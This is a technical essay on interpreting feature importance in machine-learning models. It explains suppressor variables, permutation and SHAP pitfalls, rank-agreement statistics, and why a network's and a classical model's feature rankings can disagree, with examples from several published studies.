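A feature can also have a large weight and no correlation with the output at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal s mixed with interference d, such as a heartbeat. Another sensor picks up only the interference:

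x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

A model can recover the signal s by computing x₁ − x₂. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two sensors rank equally by absolute weight. But if s and d are unrelated and have equal variance, x₁ has an R² of 0.5 with the output and x₂ has an R² of zero. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because it is unrelated to the model's output but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in x₁.

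Adding a third feature turns the tie into a reversal. Let s, d and an unrelated feature x₃ each have variance 1, and let the output be x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. Then x₂ has a larger absolute weight than x₃ (1 versus 0.5) but a lower R² (0 versus 0.2).

In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor twice the weight of the informative feature. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with the informative feature, 0.04 with the suppressor and 0.92 with the weighted sum of the two. The suppressor's weight is larger partly because the suppressor varies much less than the informative feature. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives about 1.8 for the informative feature and 0.8 for the suppressor. This ranks the informative feature first, but the suppressor's scaled weight is still far from zero.

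Mistaking weights for a map of where the signal is could cause practical harm. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who could remove the wrong tissue by using a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses such cases to dispute the common view, which it attributes to Rudin and others, that linear models are easy to interpret.

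Other measures also assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a classification task with one informative feature and one suppressor. With a correlation of 0.8 between the noise in the two features, and the paper's illustrative variances, the formulas give weights of 0.70 and −0.71, respectively. The permutation importances are 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. SHAP also gives the suppressor a nonzero value. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such measures "suppressor attributors", and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the problem for non-linear models.

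Whether this is an error depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the true label, so by their definition a suppressor should get zero importance. But the model uses the suppressor, since changing x₂ changes the output one for one. The weight is therefore the better measure here of what the model uses, while R² is better for finding what varies with its outputs. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance measures, also warns that measures based on prediction error are not equivalent to measures of statistical dependence.

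For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

pattern_j = Cov(x_j, output)

This is zero for the suppressor in all the examples above. If the features have equal variance, it also ranks them in the same order as single-feature R². So the recommended substitute for weights is essentially the measure researchers already use for networks. Studies of the brain and body now use it routinely. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* correlates a model's predictions with each of 317 body measurements, and *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* computes the covariance between each brain connection and the predicted score.

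### Weights against R² in the translationese study

Pylypenko and colleagues ranked the features by weight for the SVM and by R² for the networks, so the rank correlation of at most 0.23 between the rankings reflects differences in both the models and the measures. The full feature list in their appendix has signs of both copies and suppressors.

The clearest copies are the forwards and backwards versions of features from language models that score one part-of-speech tag at a time. By SVM weight, the two log probabilities rank 8th and 9th, and the two pairs of perplexities rank 33rd and 34th, and 58th and 59th. We would expect these adjacent ranks if the SVM splits the weight evenly between copies. The six features with the smallest weights are perplexities of sequences of three to five tags, which probably overlap heavily. All six are significantly related to the outputs of all three networks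 and to the true labels.

Paragraph length may be a suppressor. A paragraph's log probability depends on both how predictable its words are and how many there are, much as x₁ combines a brain signal with a heartbeat. A linear model can use paragraph length to remove the effect of word count from the log probability. Length would then get a large weight even if translations and originals did not differ in length, and it is the SVM's top feature. The log probabilities of two-tag sequences, forwards and backwards, rank 5th and 6th by weight, although neither is significantly related to the true labels. These are only hints, since large weights could also reflect quirks of a model that was barely better than guessing.

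The researchers also divided each feature by its largest absolute value before training the SVM, so a single very long paragraph could inflate the weight of length without affecting its R².

The missing control is to regress the SVM's own output scores on each feature and rank the features by R². Comparing this ranking with the SVM's weights would show how much the choice of measure matters, since both describe the same model. Comparing it with the networks' rankings, which also use R², would show how much the models differ. This takes 108 simple regressions and no new training.

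There is a mathematical reason to expect a result well above 0.23. When researchers fit a linear model by minimising squared error, its errors on the training data are uncorrelated with every feature. Each feature therefore has the same covariance with the output as with the true label, which gives

r(feature, output) = r(feature, label) / r(output, label)

The denominator is the same for every feature, so ranking the features by R² with the model's outputs gives the same order as ranking them by R² with the true labels. The networks' rankings were similar to the ranking for the true labels, so a least-squares model's R² ranking would probably be close to theirs. However, an SVM minimises a different kind of error, and this one predicted the labels poorly. Its outputs may depend on the features quite differently from how the labels do, so the actual figure is hard to predict.

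A high correlation in this control would suggest that the mismatch was largely due to the measures. It would not show that the SVM and the networks use the same features, because label confounding could make both rankings reproduce the ranking for the true labels.

### A network and its equivalent tree

Even under a single measure, two models that make the same predictions can have different importance values. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* with RENTT, a method that converts a network into an equivalent decision tree. RENTT relies on a common type of network unit that outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum unchanged. For all inputs that activate the same units, the network reduces to one linear formula. The tree's branches test which units are active, layer by layer, and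 each endpoint holds the matching formula.

Most of the networks were small, with two hidden layers of eight and four units, and took in tables of features instead of raw text or images. On the researchers' data, each tree gave the same outputs as its network to within the computer's rounding error. Monke and colleagues then applied five importance measures to both versions:

- SHAP, as described above.
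- LIME, which fits a linear surrogate around one example.
- BreakDown, which fixes the features of one example one after another and records how the average prediction changes.
- Shapley Effects, which divides the variance of the model's outputs among the features.
- SAGE, which divides the model's predictive performance among them.

On tasks that predict a quantity, the values from SHAP and LIME typically differed between network and tree by 2% to 58% of their average size, while BreakDown's values usually differed by less than 5%. The differences were often much larger on classification tasks. BreakDown's values differed by 226% on a dataset of iris flowers and 278% on one of car evaluations. Shapley Effects and SAGE were more stable, with differences of about 3% to 18% on most datasets, but on the most complex dataset the differences reached 321% for Shapley Effects and 141% for SAGE.

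This is puzzling, because all five measures work by feeding inputs to a model and recording its outputs. If two models give the same output for every input, only random sampling should make their values differ. Monke and colleagues suggest that the measures may be sensitive to sharp boundaries between classes, or that very small average values may inflate the percentages. Another possible cause is that the conversion drops every branch of the tree that no example in the data reaches. The measures use artificial combinations of feature values, some of which may need a dropped branch. The two versions would then be equivalent on the data but not on the inputs used to calculate importance.

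Two importance measures can give features different values but rank them in the same order. Monke and colleagues also calculated importance directly from the linear formulas, by multiplying each weight by the feature's value and averaging the absolute values of the products. For a network trained on the function 4x₀ + x₁ + 0.001x₂, Shapley Effects gave x₀ about 17 times the importance of x₁. We should expect a factor of about 16, because Shapley Effects are based on variance, which grows with the square of the weight. The researchers, however, regard the result as a distortion because the weights differ only by a factor of four. Both methods ranked the three features in the same order.

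The linear formulas gave largely the same feature order as Shapley Effects and SAGE on five of eight datasets. The orders essentially didn't agree for the car evaluations, and they were partly reversed for the most complex dataset.

### Shuffled features and impossible inputs

A known weakness of permutation importance is that it relies on artificial inputs. Ewald and colleagues describe a model that outputs x₁ − x₂, where the two features are always identical, so the output is zero for every real example. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match and raises the average squared error from 1 to 3. Permutation importance is therefore 2, although x₁ has no effect on any prediction the model would make in practice. In a simulation, they found a similar pattern in a trained linear model, which included the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features unrelated to the target.

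Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, note that shuffling real data can produce retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born. The model never saw such cases in training, so its predictions for them may be wild. The researchers' main remedy restricts the shuffling:

1. Convert each feature to a normal distribution while keeping the order of its values.
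2. Predict the feature from all the others.
3. Shuffle only the errors of these predictions among the examples.
4. Add the shuffled errors back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale.

The new values stay within the feature's original range and roughly preserve its relation to the other features.

Restricting the shuffling can change which features rank highest. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with interactions on Boston house prices, and it reached a test R² of 0.92. With ordinary shuffling, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots, with an importance of about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so shuffling this one feature made the predictions far worse than always guessing the average price. Restricted shuffling reduced its importance to 0.72, and the property tax rate and access to highways moved to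 the top. Another restriction uses knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the real ones. It left the zoning feature at 54, so a feature's importance also depends on which restriction is used.

SHAP had the same problem with this model. For a house worth $8,800, which the model valued at $6,000, SHAP assigned the tax rate a contribution of $448,000. One of the predictions used in the calculation was −$1 million. Ordinary shuffling affected other models less. It inflated the importance of a neural network's leading features without displacing them, and it had little effect on a random forest.

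Restricted permutation keeps the inputs realistic, but it measures only how much worse the model predicts without the information unique to a feature. A feature with a near-copy can therefore still rank below one with half its weight. In a simulated test with ten features, x₁ and x₂ each had a weight of 1 and x₇ had a weight of 0.5. When all the features were unrelated, x₁ had an importance of 0.167 and x₇ had 0.042. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the correct value for x₁ under restricted permutation was only 0.033, below the 0.044 for x₇.

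## Measuring agreement between a network's ranking and a classical model's

The network's and the classical model's feature rankings should ideally come from the same importance measure. Researchers usually compare them with a single rank correlation, but two rankings can look almost identical by one statistic and completely different by another. A value such as 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much each model's ranking changes when the model is retrained.

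### Four statistics

Spearman's ρ depends on squared differences in rank, so one feature that moves ten places lowers it as much as a hundred features that move one place each.

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of features. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature ahead, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

As *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out, τ is a rescaled version of the share of concordant pairs. The rankings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 from the first section agree on seven of the ten pairs, so τ is 0.4. The same rankings have a ρ of 0.6, so a τ from one study isn't comparable with a ρ from another.

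Top-k overlap ignores everything below rank k. The usual version is the Jaccard index:

J = (features in both top-k lists) / (features in at least one of them)

If two top-five lists share three features, they contain seven different features together, and J = 3/7 = 0.43. The order of features within the lists does not affect J.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for comparing search results. It compares the top 1 of both lists, then the top 2, the top 3 and so on, with less weight at each step:

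RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

A₃ is the share of their top three features that the lists have in common. When the lists contain the same n features, Aₙ and every later term equal 1. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.9, the first five terms have 41% of the weight.

### An example with 47 features

Suppose two models rank the same 47 features. The second ranking exchanges ranks 1 to 5 with ranks 6 to 10 and leaves the other 37 features in place. Ten features move five places each, so the squared differences add up to 250 and

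ρ = 1 − 6 × 250 / (47 × (47² − 1)) = 0.986

Only 25 of the 1,081 pairs change order, which gives a τ of 0.954. Yet the two top-five lists have no feature in common.

If the models instead agree exactly on the top five features and put the other 42 in unrelated orders, the average ρ falls to 0.29.

| Two rankings of 47 features | ρ | τ | Top-5 Jaccard | RBO (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–5 exchanged with 6–10 | 0.986 | 0.954 | 0 | 0.51 |
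| Same top five, the rest shuffled (average) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Everything shuffled (average) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

For someone who wants to know whether two models rely on the same few features, the second pair agrees better, even though its ρ is much lower. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces an importance measure for dependent features, therefore reports both a full-ranking statistic and a top-k statistic.

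Researchers should choose k and p before they see the results, because both can change the scores. In the first row, setting k = 10 would raise the Jaccard score from 0 to 1. Setting p = 1 − 1/n, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, would raise RBO from 0.51 to 0.87.

### The long tail of unimportant features

In many datasets, a few features matter and most barely do. Suppose both models ignore 37 of the 47 features and rank the other ten in unrelated orders. If the ignored features all get the same average rank, as is usual for ties, the average ρ is still 0.98, nearly all of it from agreement about which features are useless.

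The tail can also lower ρ even when nothing that noticeably affects the predictions has changed. If the 37 features have tiny importances instead of zeros, and noise determines their order, the average ρ drops from 0.98 to 0.50.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends replacing rank correlation with ordinary correlation between the importance values, which small differences hardly affect. Suppose four features have importances of 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 in one model and 0.90, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 in the other. The rank correlation (ρ) is only 0.2, while the ordinary correlation is 0.999. Ordinary correlation works best when both models use the same importance measure, since R² and weights are on different scales. It can also depend almost entirely on one dominant feature, as in this example.

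Another option is to compute ρ only for features that users care about, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) does. Choosing the features from the rankings, however, biases ρ. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) compared two kinds of network and a tree-based model, using only features that were in at least one model's top 30 out of 405. The three pairwise correlations ranged from −0.20 to −0.03. A feature outside one model's top 30 was included only if it was in another's, so even unrelated rankings would have a ρ well below zero. These results are therefore not good evidence that the models have nothing in common.

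*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that breaking ties by an arbitrary label inflates agreement, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Sorting unused features by their column in the dataset would do the same. Near-copies of features lower measured agreement, because the Jaccard index counts a mismatch when one model uses a feature and the other uses its near-copy. *MCIR* handles this by reporting a separate overlap for groups of interchangeable features.

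### What to compare the agreement with

The lowest baseline is a shuffled ranking. Across random orderings of n features, ρ averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), so a given positive ρ is stronger evidence of agreement when there are more features.

| Features | Standard deviation of ρ by chance | ρ needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | Impossible |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 47 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
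| 108 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Four features can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings have a one in twelve chance of being identical or exactly reversed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that ρ can take only 11 values with four features, and therefore does not interpret negative averages as real disagreement.

For top-k overlap, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives the approximate Jaccard index expected by chance among N features:

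J by chance = k / (2N − k)

For the top five of 47 features, the overlap expected by chance is 5/89, or about 0.06. Dividing the observed overlap by this number shows how many times higher than chance it is.

Any two models that learn something from the same data will probably agree to some extent, so a shuffled baseline is easy to beat. A more demanding baseline is the agreement between copies of the same model trained with different random seeds, the numbers that set the initial weights and other random choices. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings from different seeds agreed at an average ρ of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network on data from elite football. A network whose ranking agreed with a classical model's at a ρ of 0.9 would be about as close to that model as to a retrained copy of itself.

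In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two correlated features are interchangeable, retraining can reverse their order half the time.

If the network's ranking agrees with itself at ρ_N across retraining runs, and the classical model's at ρ_C, a rough ceiling on their agreement with each other is

ceiling ≈ √(ρ_N × ρ_C)

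With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the ceiling is 0.85, even if both models have the same underlying ranking. The formula comes from the theory of measurement error and is only approximate for ranks, but it gives researchers a more realistic target than 1.

Researchers can estimate how the agreement would vary with different data by drawing bootstrap samples of the training examples, retraining both models on each sample and recomputing the agreement. Changing the seed doesn't show this variation. Resampling only the test examples takes less computation, but it misses the variation that comes from training.

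The importance measure can also add noise. SHAP fills in missing features from a background sample, and Hwang and colleagues varied this sample separately from the model's seed. On a credit dataset with ten features, they repeatedly explained the same predictions of the same trained network, drawing 100 background examples each time. The top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. These explanations were for single predictions, and averaging over many examples should give a steadier ranking. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background on their two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones.

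Averaging over models also makes rankings more stable. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduces reversals to below 1%, with ties for interchangeable features. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the combined prediction of several models gave more stable rankings than explaining each model and averaging the results.

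For networks that read text, an untrained model is another control. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ranked the words and word pieces in each text by importance and compared the top quarter between copies of a network. When they measured importance with SHAP, the average Jaccard index across 16 combinations of network and dataset was 0.65 between two trained copies and 0.29 between a trained copy and one whose final layers had random weights. Chance would give about 0.14. With a simpler measure based on gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each word, the two figures were 0.68 and 0.69, so the overlap between trained copies on this measure reveals nothing about what the final layers learned.

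Comparing two classical models with each other helps show whether a network's agreement with them is unusually low. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) reports one set of comparisons in which the rankings of two tree-based models agreed at 0.58 to 0.83, while a network's ranking agreed with theirs at only 0.18 to 0.24.

### Freight: high correlation, different leading features

Three studies from 2026 show how much these choices matter. In each study, all the models received the same table of features, so the researchers could apply SHAP or a similar measure directly to the networks, unlike with networks that read raw text or images.

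In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by truck or ship. The models were logistic regression, three neural networks of different sizes, a random forest and gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The data covered 5,964 shipments and 47 features, 43 of which were yes-or-no indicators for the destination country or product group. Average accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%.

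Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's SHAP importances over 20 training runs and compared the results between models. ρ ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but the average top-five Jaccard index was only 0.44, or about three shared features. The number shared ranged from one to all five, depending on the pair of models. They attribute the high ρ to the many features that every model ranks as unimportant.

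Logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied heavily on destination and product group, while the largest network and the tree-based models relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. The main division was therefore not between networks and classical models. A study with only one network could have concluded either that networks resemble logistic regression or that they don't, depending on which network it used.

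Agreement between single training runs of the same model provides a baseline. Over all 47 features, logistic regression's rankings agreed best, at 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree-based models. The order reversed for the top five features, where gradient boosting had a Jaccard index of 0.80, the random forest 0.76, and the smallest network 0.38. The tree-based models ranked their top features consistently across runs, but the order of their lower-ranked features varied more.

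The tree-based models therefore agreed better with every other model (at least 0.83) than with themselves. This happened because the comparison between models used averages of 20 runs, which removed much of the noise in the tail. Two such averages for the same tree-based model should agree at about 0.98, according to a standard formula for averaged measurements. A fair baseline would use equal amounts of averaging, for example by comparing the average of ten runs with the average of the other ten.

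Each run also used a new split into training and test data, so the baseline combines the effects of seeds and resampling. Logistic regression has essentially no random starting point, so most of the gap between its score and 1 must come from the changing data and SHAP's own sampling.

### Electrospinning: agreement on one feature out of four

Electrospinning uses a high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, trained 21 models on 96 experiments to predict fibre diameter from four features. The models included linear models, tree-based models and neural networks. They used SHAP to measure the importance of each feature.

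All 21 models ranked the concentration of the solution first. The average ρ between models was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues describe as moderate overall agreement. But if two models agree on the first of four features and order the other three at random, their expected ρ is 0.60. The study also reports an average overlap of 0.778 for the top three features, which is the value expected from the same random ordering. On average, the models therefore agreed no better than chance on the order of the other three features.

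The averages conceal a pattern, however. The published means and standard deviations of the ranks are enough to work out how many models gave each feature each rank:

| Feature | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution concentration | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Applied voltage | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance to collector | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

Fifteen models ranked distance third. About half of them ranked flow rate second and voltage last, and the rest ranked voltage second and flow rate last. Two groups of models with opposite rankings can produce the same average ρ as random rankings, so the individual correlations are useful too. Mahdian and colleagues found higher agreement among the tree-based models and lower agreement between families, especially between linear models and networks.

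### Gravitational-wave glitches: a different measure for each kind of model

Glitches are short bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detectors. Manoharan and Cleaver (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Multiclass Classification of LIGO Gravitational Wave Glitches*, sorted about 500,000 of them into 24 classes using nine features, such as duration and peak frequency. They trained nine networks and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. For each class, they computed ρ between a network's ranking of the features by importance and XGBoost's.

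| Network | Median ρ with XGBoost |
|---|---|
| NODE | 0.72 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.66 |
| TabTransformer | 0.43 |
| AutoInt | 0.37 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.36 |
| GATE | 0.35 |
| GANDALF | 0.32 |
| TabNet | −0.10 |
| DANet | −0.13 |

NODE's ranking agreed most closely with XGBoost's, which makes sense because NODE is built from layers of soft decision trees. With nine features, a single ρ has to reach about 0.70 to be significant, and only NODE's median does. A median over 24 classes is stronger evidence than one correlation, but the classes are not independent tests because they all come from the same two models. Low agreement didn't imply poor predictions, since Manoharan and Cleaver call DANet, whose agreement was low, the best-performing model in their analysis of individual classes.

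The importance measures differed too. XGBoost's values came from a version of SHAP for trees, and the networks' from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Agreement among several of the networks was about 0.6 to 0.8, and their agreement with XGBoost was weaker. Manoharan and Cleaver attribute this partly to the difference between the two methods. Computing permutation importance for all ten models would remove that difference. Comparing each network's rankings across the 15 seeds they used to measure accuracy could also show how consistent its ranking is.

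### The translationese result against these baselines

In the translationese study, the SVM's ranking of 108 features correlated only weakly with the networks' rankings, with a ρ of at most 0.23. Compared with randomly shuffled rankings, a ρ of 0.23 has a p-value of about 0.02. This p-value probably overstates the evidence for agreement, because many of the features are near-copies of each other and the study effectively has far fewer than 108 independent features.

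The highest ρ achievable depends on how stable both rankings are, and only the networks' stability is known. The three networks' rankings agreed with each other at 0.76 or more, so noise in them can't account for a ρ as low as 0.23. The SVM's ranking may be less stable, because its accuracy is low and its features overlap. If retraining the SVM on bootstrap samples gave rankings that agreed at only 0.3, and the networks' rankings agreed with themselves at 0.9, the highest achievable ρ would be about 0.52. The observed 0.23 would then be a little under half of that.

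## What follows when the two rankings disagree

A low rank correlation between a network's ranking and a classical model's, such as the 0.23 in the translationese study, has at least five possible causes. Only some of them mean the models use different features. The checks in this table start with the one that takes the least work and end with one that makes sense only after the others.

| Possible cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
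|---|---|---|
| Different importance measures | Rank both models by the same measure | Agreement rises sharply |
| Unstable estimates | Retrain each model several times | A model's rankings agree with each other hardly better than with the other model's |
| Classical model too weak | Train a stronger model on the same features | Accuracy rises and the ranking moves towards the network's |
| Learned information that no listed feature captures | Train a flexible surrogate of the network | Fidelity stays low within each class |
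| Equally accurate models that rely on different features | Look for other accurate models with different rankings | The disputed features have a wide range of importance |

Several causes can operate at once, so finding one is no reason to skip the remaining checks.

### The measure and the noise

The quickest check, suggested earlier for the translationese study, is to rank the features for both models by single-feature R². If the rankings then agree much more closely, most of the mismatch came from using different measures.

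*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna, Han and colleagues, shows how much the measure alone can matter. The researchers applied LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods to the same trained models and compared their explanations of each prediction. For a network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers used enough samples for the results to settle. Some pairs of gradient methods also consistently agreed while others consistently disagreed, which suggests that the methods compute different things.

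This "disagreement problem" is common in practice. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 (84%) had often seen them disagree. In a separate online study, 14 people said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven resolved it by personal rules of thumb, such as how easy a method was to implement or how recent it was. Five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper reports that 86% had no principled solution, which is 12 of these 14 people.

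The next check is whether the rankings survive retraining. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least five copies of a model and testing each pair of features separately. For two features, let d be the difference between their importances in one copy. With M copies,

Z = (average of d) / (standard deviation of d / √M)

and the order of the two features counts as unstable if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose the differences in five copies are 0.04, −0.02, 0.05, −0.01 and 0.02. Their average is 0.016 and their standard deviation is 0.030, so Z is about 1.2. The first feature is ahead in three copies out of five, but its lead is not reliable. With so few copies, the usual t-test threshold of 2.78 would be safer than 1.96.

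Correlated features are the main source of such instability. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised account of gradient boosting, when two features have correlation ρ, the one that the first tree happens to use ends up with 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. At a correlation of 0.9 that is a factor of 5.3, and a different seed can reverse which feature ranks higher. We can learn little about the two models from a mismatch that involves only pairs of highly correlated features.

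### A weak model or a missing feature

The translationese SVM classified only 58.9% of the test paragraphs correctly, so there was little reason to expect its ranking to match those of much more accurate networks.

Training a random forest or gradient boosting model on the same 108 features would help show why the SVM did badly. If accuracy rose close to the networks' and the ranking moved towards theirs, the SVM's linear form was the problem. The room classifier that depends on the combination of window and season is an extreme case of this problem. A linear model is right half the time, and noise determines the order of its two near-zero weights, while a tree classifies every room correctly. If the stronger model also stayed near 60%, the features probably lack the information that the networks use.

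A flexible surrogate of the network tests this more directly. If its fidelity is high within each class, missing information is not the main cause of the mismatch. If its fidelity stays low, the scores probably depend on something the listed features don't capture.

Whatever else influences the network's scores may be irrelevant to the task. To find out, researchers can add the network's score to the inputs of their strongest classical model and test it on new examples. If accuracy rises from, say, 75% to 90%, the score contains information about the true label that the classical model did not extract. That information could still come from listed features that the classical model combines badly, so researchers should try stronger classical models first.

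When an unlisted feature drives the network's predictions, the R² ranking mostly shows how strongly each listed feature correlates with the unlisted one. For example, a network that detects literally translated idioms might seem to rely on adverbs if passages with such idioms contain more adverbs.

In the translationese study, the choice of measures, noise and the weakness of the SVM could each explain part of the mismatch. The correlation of 0.23 is therefore poor evidence that the networks use different features than an accurate classical model would.

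### Equally good models and model class reliance

Two accurate models can rank features differently even when both rankings are stable and use the same measure. Many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose measuring importance across all of these models. They start from the reliance of a single model f on a feature:

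model reliance = (error of f after shuffling the feature) / (error of f before shuffling)

A model's reliance on a feature is its permutation importance expressed as a ratio, where 1 means that shuffling the feature makes no difference to the error and 2 means that it doubles the error. Within a fixed class of models, such as all linear models, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is at most ε above that of a chosen reference model. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on the feature within this set.

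Suppose we want to predict how difficult a text is from its sentence length and word length, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The two features have a correlation of 0.9. Difficulty is their average plus unrelated noise with a variance of 0.5. We consider only linear models whose two weights add up to 1, and we accept any model whose average squared error is at most 10% above the best model's.

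| Weight on sentence length | Weight on word length | Squared error | Reliance on sentence length | Reliance on word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 4.45 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 4.45 |

The last two models rank the features in opposite orders, yet each has an R² of 0.62 with the true difficulty, compared with 0.66 for the best model. Model class reliance ranges from 1.00 to 4.45 for each feature. If the features were uncorrelated, the same 10% allowance would give a range of only 1.62 to 2.20, because every good model would have to use both.

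If the lowest reliance in the range is high, every good model relies heavily on the feature. If the highest is close to 1, no good model makes much use of it, and researchers can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A wide range, as in this example, means that the data are consistent with both rankings. A network and a classical model could then disagree about these features without either being wrong.

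Looking at each range separately can mislead. Both ranges here start at 1, but no good model can ignore both features at once, since predicting the average difficulty for every text gives a squared error of 1.45. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) addresses this by recording each good model's reliance on all the features together. Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version of reliance that, like restricted permutation, counts only the information unique to a feature. For the model that uses only sentence length, this lowers the reliance from 4.45 to 1.35.

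Finding all the good models is difficult. Fisher and colleagues could compute the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but computing it for neural networks remained an open problem. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) solves the problem for small decision trees by listing every good one. For other models, researchers can train many versions, discard the inaccurate ones and record the lowest and highest reliance they find. Apart from sampling error, the true range is at least as wide as the one they record. The range can also change with the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that importance measures computed over the Rashomon set can be unstable.

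The same idea can strengthen a surrogate analysis. Fisher and colleagues studied the COMPAS scores of 3,373 defendants in Florida. They computed how much any accurate surrogate in a flexible class could rely on race and sex, rather than fitting a single surrogate. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate surrogate relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can confirm without access to COMPAS. That assumption is still weaker than the one required to trust a single linear model.

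### Same predictions, different top features

Models with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, removed some of this difference by comparing only predictions on which the models agreed. The study used 24 datasets and five models: logistic regression, a random forest and three forms of gradient boosting. On average, all five predicted the same class for 68% of the test examples. For each of these examples, Thackshanaramana ranked the features by SHAP for every model and compared the rankings between pairs of models.

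Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. Among pairs that combined a tree-based model with logistic regression, 87.6% did. On census data about income, the gradient-boosting model XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. Auditors checking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which model they examined.

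These percentages overstate the disagreement, since two models that share two of their top three features count as different. The median dataset in the study has 20 features, so two unrelated rankings would differ on at least one of the top three 99.9% of the time. They would share none of the three 60% of the time, but only 8.0% of the pairs shared none.

To check for estimation noise, Thackshanaramana repeated the SHAP calculations on the same models. The version for trees gave identical results all ten times. The version for logistic regression, which relies on random samples, had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. Sampling noise in SHAP therefore can't explain much of the disagreement.

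But the check doesn't cover every difference between the models. It counts two predictions as the same if they give the same class, even if their probabilities are 0.51 and 0.99. The two versions of SHAP may also treat correlated features differently. The gap in average ρ between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.26 with SHAP but 0.08 with LIME, which worked the same way for all the models. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, but part of the larger gap may come from the difference between the SHAP versions.

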